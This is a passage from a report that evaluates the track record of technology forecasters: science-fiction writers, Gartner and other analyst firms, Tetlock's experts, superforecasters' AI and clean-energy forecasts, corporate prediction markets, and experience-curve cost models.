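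### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, reached a more favourable conclusion about a different group in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future, so he asked the research firm Arb to grade the predictions in the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, and they were famous for their stories rather than for successful forecasts.

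In about eight weeks, Arb's researchers searched 475 files, roughly a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and had contractors grade hundreds of predictions. Karnofsky's figures cover predictions made at least 30 years ahead. His hit rates exclude those that the graders called ambiguous or near misses, which the last column counts as misses.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without them | Hit rate if they are misses |
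|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction by how far it departed from what people believed at the time. On the difficult ones, Asimov was right 10 times out of 21, Clarke 14 out of 24, and Heinlein once out of 17. Heinlein's correct predictions overall included one that nobody would have invented time travel. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a crewed expedition would be in the works, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road.

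Karnofsky calls Asimov impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein bad. He concludes that the three were mediocre as a group but not clueless. He argues that they were making casual guesses, so people who now spend thousands of hours on a forecast and state probabilities should do better.

Luu argues that Karnofsky should not have left out near misses, because they are still misses. Luu also objects that Arb counted some passages as correct that were hardly predictions, such as a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting. Finally, Luu argues that adding probabilities to a forecast doesn't help if the forecaster made up the most important numbers.

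Allowing for the first objection lowers each writer's hit rate by less than 10 percentage points, so all three still score far above Luu's futurists. The dates are a more serious problem. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb's researchers usually assigned one based on the writer's average time horizon. This makes the predictions much easier to fulfil than Kaku's claims about 2020. Only 18 of the graded predictions were difficult, concerned technology and had a definite date of their own. Eleven came true, a higher rate than for the whole set, but 18 predictions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

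The figures therefore don't show that novelists are better forecasters than professional futurists. Karnofsky admits that he has no benchmark for a good score and had to judge for himself how hard the predictions were. He also had a stake in the answer, because he was defending his own long-range forecasts about AI. A fair comparison would require the same graders to score predictions from both groups with the names removed.

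### Trend reports and foresight firms

Annual trend reports rarely score the previous edition's forecasts. The State of AI Report is an exception, and its publishers have now added the results for 2025. They count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses across 69 forecasts. Subtracting their earlier total leaves two hits, five partial hits and three misses for the latest ten forecasts, well below the usual hit rate. The published scores let readers see this poor year along with the better ones, though ten forecasts are too few to show a decline.

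Foresight firms publish even less, partly because much of their work belongs to clients. The best evidence about this kind of work is still Andy Hines's grading of forecasts that he and his colleagues made. He judged about two-thirds of them to be on track.

Hines argues that forecasts should above all provoke thought. On this view, a client who has thought through several possible futures will notice changes sooner and react faster, even if none of those futures happens. For example, a hospital might plan for a month without deliveries because a futurist described a war. The plan would still help if an epidemic interrupted its supplies instead.

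The usual example is the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s its planners described a future in which oil producers forced up prices, so Shell's managers had thought about the problem before the 1973 oil crisis. But people tell this story because the scenario came true. If oil had stayed cheap, the same exercise might have provoked just as much thought, but few people outside Shell would have heard of it.

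Some futurists also want credit for accuracy only when they are right. Toffler wrote in *Future Shock* that "no serious futurist deals in 'predictions'" and asked readers to mentally add "probably" wherever he had written "will". Yet Luu cites a report that Toffler and his wife and collaborator, Heidi, claimed on their website to have predicted the break-up of the Soviet Union and the reunification of Germany. Dixon wrote that *Futurewise* had "stood the test of time" and listed the trends he had got right.

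Foresight firms that make no such claims deserve a different test, but "it made us think" is too easy to satisfy, because a horoscope can also make people think. Thinking about the wrong things also does harm, because it uses up managers' limited time and a vivid story can make an unlikely event seem probable.

### How to test whether foresight is useful

Foresight work is supposed to keep clients from overlooking important developments. A grader could therefore ask independent experts to list the ten developments that mattered most to an industry over the past decade, then count how many of them appeared in a firm's reports at the start of that decade. The grader would also have to count every other possibility in the reports, because clients would find it harder to pick out eight important developments from 400 possibilities than from 20.

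An experiment could test whether foresight workshops affect companies' decisions. Suppose 40 companies apply for a workshop and a lottery gives places to 20. Two years later a supplier fails, and 12 of the companies that attended have a back-up plan, compared with seven of the others. Even a gap this large could easily be luck with such small groups. A convincing trial would need several times as many companies, and few foresight firms could enrol that many clients.

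Rohrbeck and Kum (2018) tried to measure the effect of foresight on profits in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*. In 2008 they assessed how much foresight each of several dozen large companies needed, given how fast its industry was changing, and compared this with what the company did. Seven years later, the companies whose foresight matched their needs were 33% more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown three times as fast.

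The researchers measured foresight seven years before the results, so a company's later success could not have influenced their rating. But the companies chose how much foresight to do, and a well-run company with money to spare can afford a foresight department and would probably have done well without one. And because the researchers rated the companies' own practices, such as how they gathered and used information about change, the result is weak evidence of whether an outside futurist's report is worth its price.

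## Why commercial forecasts err, and in which directions

Commercial forecasters sometimes overestimate a technology's growth and sometimes underestimate it, depending partly on how far the technology has already spread. Mobile phones and AI spending, for example, both grew faster than research firms expected.

### Four patterns and their exceptions

Nobody appears to have measured how often each kind of error occurs in commercial forecasts. The cases below are either famous or had outcomes that somebody happened to measure, so they show that each pattern exists but not how common it is.

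| Pattern | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters expect fashionable technologies too early | The metaverse, shopping by voice assistant | Deloitte's billion smartphones in 2013, which arrived on time |
| They miss important technologies | The smartphone, missing from Gartner's chart until 2006 | Kurzweil's early forecasts of conversational AI |
| They underestimate fast growth once it starts | Mobile phones after 2002, AI spending after 2022 | Connected devices by 2020, which Cisco and Gartner put far too high |
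| They extend recent growth, or a recent slump | Online trade in 2000, PC sales in 2009 | Mobile phones, where analysts assumed that growth would slow |

The PC forecast shows that extending a trend can also make analysts too pessimistic. In the large samples of long-range forecasts, events came late about as often as early, but those averages leave out events that never happened.

Forecasters who don't know where an S-curve will level off can either underestimate fast growth or extend it too far. Suppose a product will eventually have 100 million users and has 2 million today, up 81% in a year. On a logistic curve, it will have 29 million in five years. An analyst who extends the 81% growth rate will forecast 38 million, about a third too high. If an analyst instead expects the market to level off at 10 million, the forecast will be at least 65% too low.

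Extending the trend is riskier once the product has 30 million users. The latest year's growth is 58%, and five more years at that rate would give 291 million users, but the true figure will be 90 million.

The forecasts that people remember also make analysts look more optimistic than they are. Suppose five firms forecast sales of $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120 billion, and actual sales are $100 billion. The firms were right on average, but a start-up raising money will quote the $120 billion forecast.

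Analysts sometimes predict a slowdown correctly. A consultant writing for SandHill recalls that Erik Keller's team at Gartner expected the year-2000 problem to slow sales of ERP software (which runs a company's accounts and orders) in 1998 rather than 1999. The consultant, who sometimes competes with analyst firms, calls it one of the best forecasts of its kind.

### Hopeful buyers and vendors

Market forecasts can be too high because the people analysts question are too optimistic. In *IT market forecasting is dangerously broken*, Chapple describes how the forecaster Chad Huston sorted IT service companies into ten groups and examined their financial reports. No group was growing by more than 5% a year, yet some research firms were forecasting about 7% for the whole sector. Over five years, that gap would make a forecast about 10% too high.

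Chapple mainly blames overly high forecasts on surveys that ask buyers what they expect to spend, because he thinks their answers are too optimistic. He also says other research firms listen to vendors who privately encourage high forecasts. He gives no survey figures and was advertising a webinar on the subject, so his explanation is less well documented than the gap between forecasts and results.

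Buyers sometimes adopt a technology faster than they expected to, as the organisations in 451 Research's survey did with generative AI. Perhaps buyers overestimate spending that needs a budget but underestimate how quickly employees will take up tools that are cheap to start using.

Repeated revisions in one direction are another sign of a flawed forecast. Chapple quotes Michael Dornan, who worked at Gartner for 20 years and remembers reviewing a draft that cut a forecast for the "umpteenth consecutive quarter". If analysts used all the available information, they would revise up about as often as down, and six cuts in a row would have only a 1 in 64 chance of happening. A long run of cuts suggests that they were too slow to give up an old growth rate. The same slowness would produce a run of increases in a boom. Gartner raised its 2026 forecasts for both IT and AI spending twice, though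 two increases could easily be chance.

Analysts can also go wrong by combining figures that don't belong together. Smith, in *Industry Analyst Art or Fiction*, criticises Gartner's prediction that by 2017 marketing chiefs would spend more on IT than IT chiefs did. By his account, Gartner compared IT budgets from one survey with telecommunications companies' marketing budgets from another, and added a university's figures on marketing budgets as a share of revenue. He saw no figure for how much of a marketing budget goes on technology, which the prediction was about. Smith ran a competing research firm and relied on others' accounts of Gartner's method, but his objection is sound if those accounts are right.

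### Attachment and expertise

Analysts' tendency to overrate the technologies they study may begin before they join a research firm, because people who expect a technology to matter are more likely to specialise in it. An analyst whose subject fades also loses readers. But the evidence that analysts become attached to their subjects consists of interviews, and a proper test would compare specialists' forecasts in their own field with their forecasts in other fields.

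Philip Tetlock made that comparison for politics and economics in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005, new edition 2017). According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts for about 20 years, until 2003, and asked them for predictions inside and outside their own fields. The experts included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists.

For each question, the experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes. *Expert Political judgment*, a chapter of online notes, gives the example of whether a government will lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. The experts made about 28,000 forecasts. Each contained three probabilities, so the total is close to the 82,361 that the Journal of Accountancy describes as questions.

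Dan Gardner and Tetlock summarise the results in Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011). The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. The blog review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* notes that the experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. But they were no more accurate in their own fields than in others, and expertise raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

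Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that when the experts he studied were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. A forecaster with that record on yes-or-no questions would have a Brier score of 0.25 (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81), the same as someone who said 50% every time.

### One big idea

Tetlock found that the experts' style of thinking mattered more to their accuracy than their qualifications or politics. He divided them into hedgehogs and foxes, terms he took from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs applied one big idea to many subjects and were more likely to call an event certain or impossible. Foxes drew on many sources and changed direction more often when explaining their views. Hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while foxes did better and sometimes beat the simple rule.

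Experts whom the media sought out made worse forecasts than their obscure colleagues, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Journalists may prefer confident experts, or such experts may seek publicity, and either would bring the worse forecasters to the public's attention.

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *Tackling Tetlock* (Bet On It) that Tetlock's study underestimates how much experts know because it left out questions they would have found too obvious. This is a fair objection to the comparison with random guessing, but a weaker one to the comparison with the simple rule, which did slightly better than the experts on the same questions. Hard questions are also the relevant ones for commercial forecasting, since clients don't pay research firms for obvious answers.

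Tetlock's questions were about politics and economics, so his results can't show how accurate Gartner or Forrester is. Technology cost trends may be steadier than election results, which would make experts' forecasts better but also make the simple rule harder to beat.

The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs in a reply to Gardner and Tetlock, arguing that nobody can follow every influence on an economy and that a few simple principles are more useful, especially in policy debates. Tetlock acknowledged that hedgehogs sometimes get far-fetched forecasts right, but only along with many far-fetched misses, according to the Long Now Foundation (2007). Kurzweil's record is similar, since his one big idea served him well on human-level AI and badly on life expectancy.

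### Who pays the analysts

Clay Ryder, an executive quoted by Influencer Relations, says that a research firm has a conflict of interest if it advises and takes money from both vendors and users. Some firms also write white papers under their own names, which vendors pay for and use as marketing.

In finance, some analysts work on behalf of companies selling shares and others on behalf of investors. Real Story Group's *The Myth of Technology Analyst Independence* complains that technology research never divided this way. Real Story Group is itself a research firm and benefits if buyers distrust its rivals.

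Most of the dispute about money concerns the Magic Quadrant, a chart on which Gartner ranks the vendors in a market by their "ability to execute" and "completeness of vision". Vendors that score high on both are "Leaders", and those that score low on both are "Niche Players". Gartner says it ranks all vendors by the same criteria and that these reflect users' needs. Gartner (2009) acknowledged that most vendors in these charts are usually clients in some way, but said that neither being a client nor the amount a vendor spends affects its position. Gartner also has a code of conduct and an ombudsman, and describes its evaluations and its paid strategic advice as "distinct channels".

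A link between paying Gartner and ranking well would not prove favouritism. Gartner says that vendors become clients because its analysts hear from thousands of users about what they want. If so, a paying vendor could move up the chart because it used the advice to improve its product, or because it learned to describe its product in terms that analysts like.

In *The Gartner Tax and Magic Quadrants*, Rich (2013), a former employee, insists that vendors can't buy a rating, though he thinks money can influence the process. He also says that analysts' pay doesn't depend at all on what vendors spend, but evidence from a later lawsuit complicates that claim.

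### ZL Technologies and NetScout

ZL Technologies sold software for archiving e-mail, and Gartner ranked it as a Niche Player. ZL sued Gartner for defamation, trade libel and false advertising in May 2009 and demanded $132 million, according to Daily Research News Online's *Judge Rules for Gartner in Damages Case* (2009). A federal judge dismissed the claims in November 2009 and again in May 2010.

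The Ninth Circuit, an appeal court, agreed in *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner Group, Inc* (2011). Gartner sells its research as objective, but it won because the judges held that its ranking was an opinion that nobody could prove true or false, which the First Amendment protected. They noted that only one of Gartner's fifteen criteria directly concerned the product, and saw no sign that Gartner had tested any products. It relied on conversations with customers and on references that vendors supplied.

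NetScout, which makes tools for monitoring computer networks, accused Gartner of rewarding vendors that bought its consulting services. NetScout had declined to buy any, and a 2014 Gartner report ranked it as a "Challenger", a less desirable rating than "Leader". The Connecticut Supreme Court's opinion in *NetScout Systems, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc.* (2020) describes in unusual detail how Gartner produced the ranking.

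On 2 December 2013, a draft showed NetScout among the Leaders. The next day, NetScout turned down a day of paid advice. A new draft on 4 December placed the company on the line between Leader and Challenger. On 5 December, the lead analyst wrote that he had "tweaked some of the weightings to give us better control", and NetScout was now clearly a Challenger.

The timing looks bad, but the court found that almost every vendor's position got worse as the analysts adjusted the chart, while NetScout's position relative to the others stayed about the same. None of the messages linked the changes to spending. NetScout's expert found a correlation between payments and rankings only by leaving out the two vendors that had paid the most, both of which ranked about level with NetScout or below it.

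NetScout's case against Gartner provided only weak evidence for or against favouritism. It covered one chart with few vendors, and the trial judge had limited NetScout's access to evidence about Gartner's dealings with other companies. A better study would follow many vendors through several years of charts and check whether those that started paying then moved up more than similar vendors that never paid.

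The court ruled for Gartner because the company's statements were opinions and NetScout had too little evidence of a pay-to-play scheme. It compared Gartner's claims of objectivity to puffery, meaning general boasts that reasonable customers don't rely on. Gartner (2020) announced that the case had "affirmed the independence and objectivity of our research", which goes well beyond the ruling. The court also said that a different kind of plaintiff with a different claim might get a different result.

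The case did establish that Gartner's analysts had an incentive to please vendors. The analysts who sold and provided consulting also helped decide the rankings, and Gartner evaluated them partly by the revenue they generated, including consulting revenue. Rich had left Gartner more than six years before he wrote, so the rules may have changed in between. Vendors also bought online reprints of the 2014 report, and a vendor is more likely to buy reprints of a report that flatters it. Readers viewed the reprints about 18,700 times, while only about 4,000 subscribers looked at the original.

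Neither case proved that Gartner favours clients in its rankings, and neither concerned technology forecasts. The suspicion that vendors' money inflates market-size forecasts is plausible but untested. A vendor that loses out in a ranking has a reason to complain, whereas a high market forecast suits every vendor in the market.

### Why errors persist

Bold forecasts bring publicity. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that diffidence is the wrong strategy for an expert who wants media attention. According to The New Yorker, television programmes kept inviting the commentator Pat Buchanan even though the website PunditTracker had given his predictions a D. The same article describes an experiment in which the psychologist Gary Wells staged a theft and questioned witnesses. Jurors found confident witnesses more persuasive, but confidence was almost useless as a guide to accuracy.

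Research firms also replace their forecasts at least once a year. If a firm forecasts a 2026 market in 2021, it will usually have published several newer figures by 2026. The last one is likely to be nearly right, even if the 2021 figure that clients used for their five-year plans was wrong by half. Dornan says that when he responded to that draft, which contained yet another cut, he suggested "perhaps not to admit that fact". Chapple doesn't report whether Gartner followed the suggestion.

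Successful forecasters have little reason to volunteer for a test. *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011) asks readers to imagine how a well-known opinion writer would react if academics wanted to score the writer's predictions. Someone with a large following would gain little from a good score and could lose customers after a bad one. Tetlock had to promise his experts anonymity before they would take part.

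Clients rarely demand such tests. Gardner and Tetlock write that companies and governments spend huge sums on forecasts and little or nothing on checking them. In Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson suspects that people who pay to associate with prestigious academics care little about accuracy, though they like to claim otherwise. If he is right and the same is true of companies that hire famous analysts, better forecasts would not necessarily win more business.

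Some clients keep using forecasts they know to be bad. During the Second World War the economist Kenneth Arrow, then a young military statistician, found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. His superiors told him that the commanding general knew this but needed them "for planning purposes".

### Which forecasts have to be defended

In *The business of expectations*, Pollock and Williams (2010) compared how Gartner is held accountable for three kinds of output. They watched an English council choose software, observed how an analyst gathered opinions for a Magic Quadrant, and attended industry conferences.

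The first kind is classification, in which Gartner decides what counts as a market and which companies belong in it. The council wanted a system for managing its dealings with residents, and its preferred supplier was a young company that Gartner's analysts had never heard of. One analyst advised against choosing it. The company replied that its product didn't fit Gartner's categories. A second analyst met the company's staff, was impressed, and told the council not to give much weight to Gartner's unfamiliarity with the company. By then some of the council's team had turned against the company, and the council soon dropped it, so Gartner had helped to decide the outcome without making a forecast that anyone could grade.

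Vendors contest the rankings fiercely, and Gartner defends them. A manager at one software company claimed to have proved that an analyst's comments on the company were wrong "in every single sentence." An analyst told Pollock and Williams that as many as 16 or 17 people might review an important or controversial report.

Bold predictions about the future were accepted much more readily. In about 2006, a Gartner analyst reviewed some of his old predictions in front of more than 200 people at a conference. In 1996 he had predicted that distance learning would be mainstream on 80% of campuses by 2001. Very few people raised their hands when he asked who thought this had come true. A few more did when he asked how many campuses had courses that were partly online.

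He had also predicted that Western Governors University, a new online institution, would have a dramatic impact on higher education. The audience laughed at the name. He replied that the university had succeeded by making other universities think about technology, and would have done so even if it had never offered a course. That defence made the prediction hard to prove wrong. He might have done better to admit that he had been too early, because Western Governors later became one of the largest universities in the United States.

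Pollock and Williams call such predictions "visions let loose". Gartner appeared to prepare them less carefully than its other research and to make little effort to defend them afterwards, and the failed predictions seemed to do it little harm. This evidence comes from one talk by one analyst, and Gartner may review its predictions more strictly for subscribers. But the finding fits Gartner's incentives, because a vendor with a low ranking knows that it has been harmed and can sue, while a company that builds a product for a market that never appears may not remember which forecast persuaded it.

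## How calibrated methods perform on technology

A failed prediction does a research firm little harm when nobody can say what would have counted as success or how confident the analyst was. Calibrated forecasters specify both in advance. People in forecasting tournaments and prediction markets put probabilities on events that the organisers define, and statistical modellers attach a margin of error to their figures. This makes their failures easy to see, including some large ones on technology.

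### How a forecasting tournament works

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same questions, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are clear. Every question has resolution criteria, which for a question about driverless taxis would cover whether a car with a safety driver counts.

Entrants can change their probabilities until a question closes, and organisers usually score every day's forecast. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the event happens. An entrant who says 60% for the first 50 days and 90% afterwards has a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.085, the average of 0.16 and 0.01. An entrant who stays at 60% throughout scores 0.16. Entrants therefore improve their scores by noticing news early, but worsen them if they jump to 90% on a false rumour.

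The organisers then combine the answers, and can give more weight to entrants with better records. If three people say 80%, 60% and 50%, the plain average is 63%. If the first gets three times the weight of each of the others, the combined forecast is 70%. Some organisers push the result further from 50%, perhaps to 80% or more, because each entrant knows only part of the evidence. If several lean the same way for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons would be more confident than any of them.

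The best-known tournament ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, paid several teams to forecast hundreds of world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and each year named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". By the project's own account, its best combined forecasts beat a control group's by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and IARPA then dropped the other teams.

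The superforecasters were not just lucky. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on regular surveys of AI experts and superforecasters, cites work by Mellers and colleagues showing that superforecasters stayed accurate for several years.

But most of the questions were about geopolitics, such as whether a leader would lose office, and few looked more than a year ahead. The project showed that organisers can find good forecasters and get better forecasts by pooling their answers, but not that these people can foresee how fast a technology will improve or spread.

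### Superforecasters on AI and clean energy

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a later tournament that included questions about technology. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known, and researchers at the institute scored the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong ...?*

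The forecasters did worst on AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual AI results on three standard language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The actual score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
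| The actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these four events had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But the events were closely related, since all depended on how fast language models improved, so this was closer to one large mistake than to four. The mistake concerned the most important technology on the list, and the superforecasters, who had the best general records, were further off than the specialists.

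On clean energy the forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters also expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 600,000. The actual amount was about 10,000 tonnes.

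Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them near the bottom 3% of the tournament. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that such rules suit many of the questions, which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, comparing a paid forecast of a slow-moving quantity with a simple extension of its trend is a useful first check for a client.

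The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, roughly the gap between an average entrant and one in the top sixth. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend. Taking the median cancels errors that differ from person to person, so it could do little about AI, where nearly everyone's forecasts were too low.

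### Revised forecasts of AI

The institute's current panel of experts and superforecasters has raised its expectations for AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's importance by 2040. On a ten-level scale with electricity at level 8, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' earlier AI forecasts had been less accurate than the experts', and their larger revision is consistent with their having learned from those errors.

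The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because the dates depend on that assumption, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, not the 50% suggested by headlines that give only the date.

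Nobody can score those dates yet, but one short-range forecast from the survey soon looked too low. The evaluation group METR measures the longest software tasks that an AI model can complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was more than four-fifths of the increase the median expert had expected over eight months, and more capable models have come out since.

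The panel's forecasts also vary widely. The median forecasts for 2030 on a test of very hard programming problems were low, but the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the problems, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A company that sees only the median would miss this disagreement.

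Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has more recent scores. Its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasting systems had 297 questions on subjects from elections to computing, including whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions and beat the best of the AI systems. The professionals had also led in each of four earlier quarters, from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though figures in *AI Forecasting in 2026* show that the gap in one of them could have been chance. In May 2026 the AI systems were approaching the accuracy of ordinary users' combined forecasts on the website but were still far behind the professionals, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

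These scores rank forecasters on a mixture of subjects, so they don't show whether technology events that Metaculus users consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Good overall calibration wouldn't show this either, because a forecaster who is too confident about technology and too hesitant about elections can still look well calibrated on average.

### Prediction markets inside companies

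In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, the price implies a chance of about 30%. An employee who thinks the chance is 50% can buy at 30 cents and expect to gain 20 cents on average, which pushes the price up. Companies hope that employees will reveal through their trades what they would not tell their managers, such as that a project is running late.

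Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and a third company they did not name. In a 2013 draft, they identified it as Koch Industries, which refines oil and makes chemicals and paper. The three companies set up their markets quite differently.

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in marketing, engineering and design | 58 chosen employees |
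| Main subjects | Whether the company would meet its quarterly goals | Weekly sales of six models, and focus groups' interest in new features | Economic figures, commodity prices and politics |
| Reward | A raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | A raffle for $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |
| Trades per participant | 48 | 10 | 220 |

Ford offers the best test, because its own experts forecast weekly car sales to plan production. They issued each forecast 11 days before the week began, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared it with the prediction market's forecast from just before the experts issued theirs. The market's mean squared error was 25% lower, so its typical error was about 13% smaller. This isn't conclusive, because with only 13 weeks of data, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two methods were equally accurate.

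Google and Koch had no official forecasts to compare with the markets, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz used the numbers that experts had chosen when setting up the contracts. For example, a product manager might divide the possible numbers of Gmail users into five equally likely ranges, and the midpoint of the middle range would serve as the manager's forecast. The markets beat these forecasts too, but the managers probably put less effort into them than Ford's experts did into theirs.

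Google's traders were too optimistic, particularly about whether projects would finish on time. Project members and their friends made about a tenth of the trades and tended to bet on good news. Mood also seems to have affected prices. When Google's share price rose 2% in a day, contracts on good outcomes cost 3 to 4 percentage points more than on a normal day, but the effect soon faded. Experienced and successful traders bet against the optimism, which had disappeared by the end of the period. Koch's prices were well calibrated from the start.

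Ford's market in new features had the worst calibration. Traders bet on whether ideas such as a built-in vacuum cleaner would interest enough people in a focus group. Contracts priced below 70 cents were much too expensive, and features with mixed support among employees apparently never reached the required level of interest. The data cover only the first 15 days, so traders had little time to learn. But of everything these markets covered, demand for a product that doesn't exist yet is closest to what research firms try to forecast.

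A company can also act on a market's forecast and change the outcome. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and its traders thought it would fail again. A manager told staff that the pessimistic betting had made the company look into the problem, and it made the hire that quarter. Anyone scoring the market would count the traders' low price as an error, although it had been useful. Although the markets had good accuracy, the companies discontinued them, a point that Information Transfer Economics' *Corporate prediction markets aggregate* (2015) attributes to the economist Robin Hanson.

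### Experience curves and cost trends

Statistical forecasters leave out opinion as far as they can and extend a pattern in past data. The best-known pattern for technology is the experience curve, which the engineer Theodore Wright described for aircraft in 1936. The cost of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

C = a × Q^(−b)

Here C is the cost of one unit, Q is the number of units ever made, a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how quickly costs fall. When Q doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2^(−b). If b is 0.322, this factor is 0.80, so each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. A battery that costs $100 when manufacturers have made a million will cost $80 at two million and $64 at four million, with each further cut requiring twice as many additional batteries as the last.

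The main alternative to Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, is a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of production. The two laws often give the same forecast. If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall by about 7% a year, and nobody can tell from the data which law holds.

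Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each formula to the data available at a past date, then compared its forecasts with actual later costs. Wright's formula did best, with Moore's close behind. A formula combining the two matched past costs well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

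These tests overstate the experience curve's accuracy because they take future production as given. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) made the same assumption for 51 products and still found the curve only about as accurate as a time trend. A forecaster would also have to predict production, which for a new technology means guessing the S-curve of adoption. The experience curve is more useful to a government that wants to know whether subsidising production will cut costs. Even then it could mislead, because cheaper products sell more, so falling costs may be causing production to grow.

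### How wrong a cost forecast is likely to be

A cost forecast is more useful to a planner who knows how far to trust it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how the error should grow if costs follow a steady trend with random shocks. In its simplest form, their formula for the average squared error (measured on the logarithm of cost) is:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

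Squared forecast error grows with the number of years ahead because yearly shocks accumulate and because an error in the estimated trend takes the forecast further off course every year. The part due to the trend grows faster. If K is the typical size of a year's shock and the trend is estimated from five past yearly changes, the squared error is 1.2K² for a one-year forecast and 100K² for a 20-year forecast. With 16 yearly changes, the 20-year figure drops to 45K².

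Farmer and Lafond checked this against more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, made in the same way as those of Nagy and colleagues. The actual squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicted, apparently mainly because good and bad years come in runs. Once they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the actual ones up to 20 years ahead. Gartner's market forecasts lack this form of calibration. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a smaller test in which researchers fitted Moore's law to transistor counts up to 2014, and every count from the next four years fell within their predicted range.

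Solar panels, for example, cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and their price had been falling by about 10% a year. Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be as high as in 2013. Their equations give a central forecast of about 15 cents per watt for 2030, with a 95% range from 2 cents to about $1.20.

By late 2024, Chinese manufacturers were selling solar panels for about 10 cents a watt, already below the central forecast for 2030. A glut had pushed some prices below cost, but the forecast still looks too cautious. The price was well within the forecast range for 2024, but a range that wide is of limited help to someone deciding whether to build a factory.

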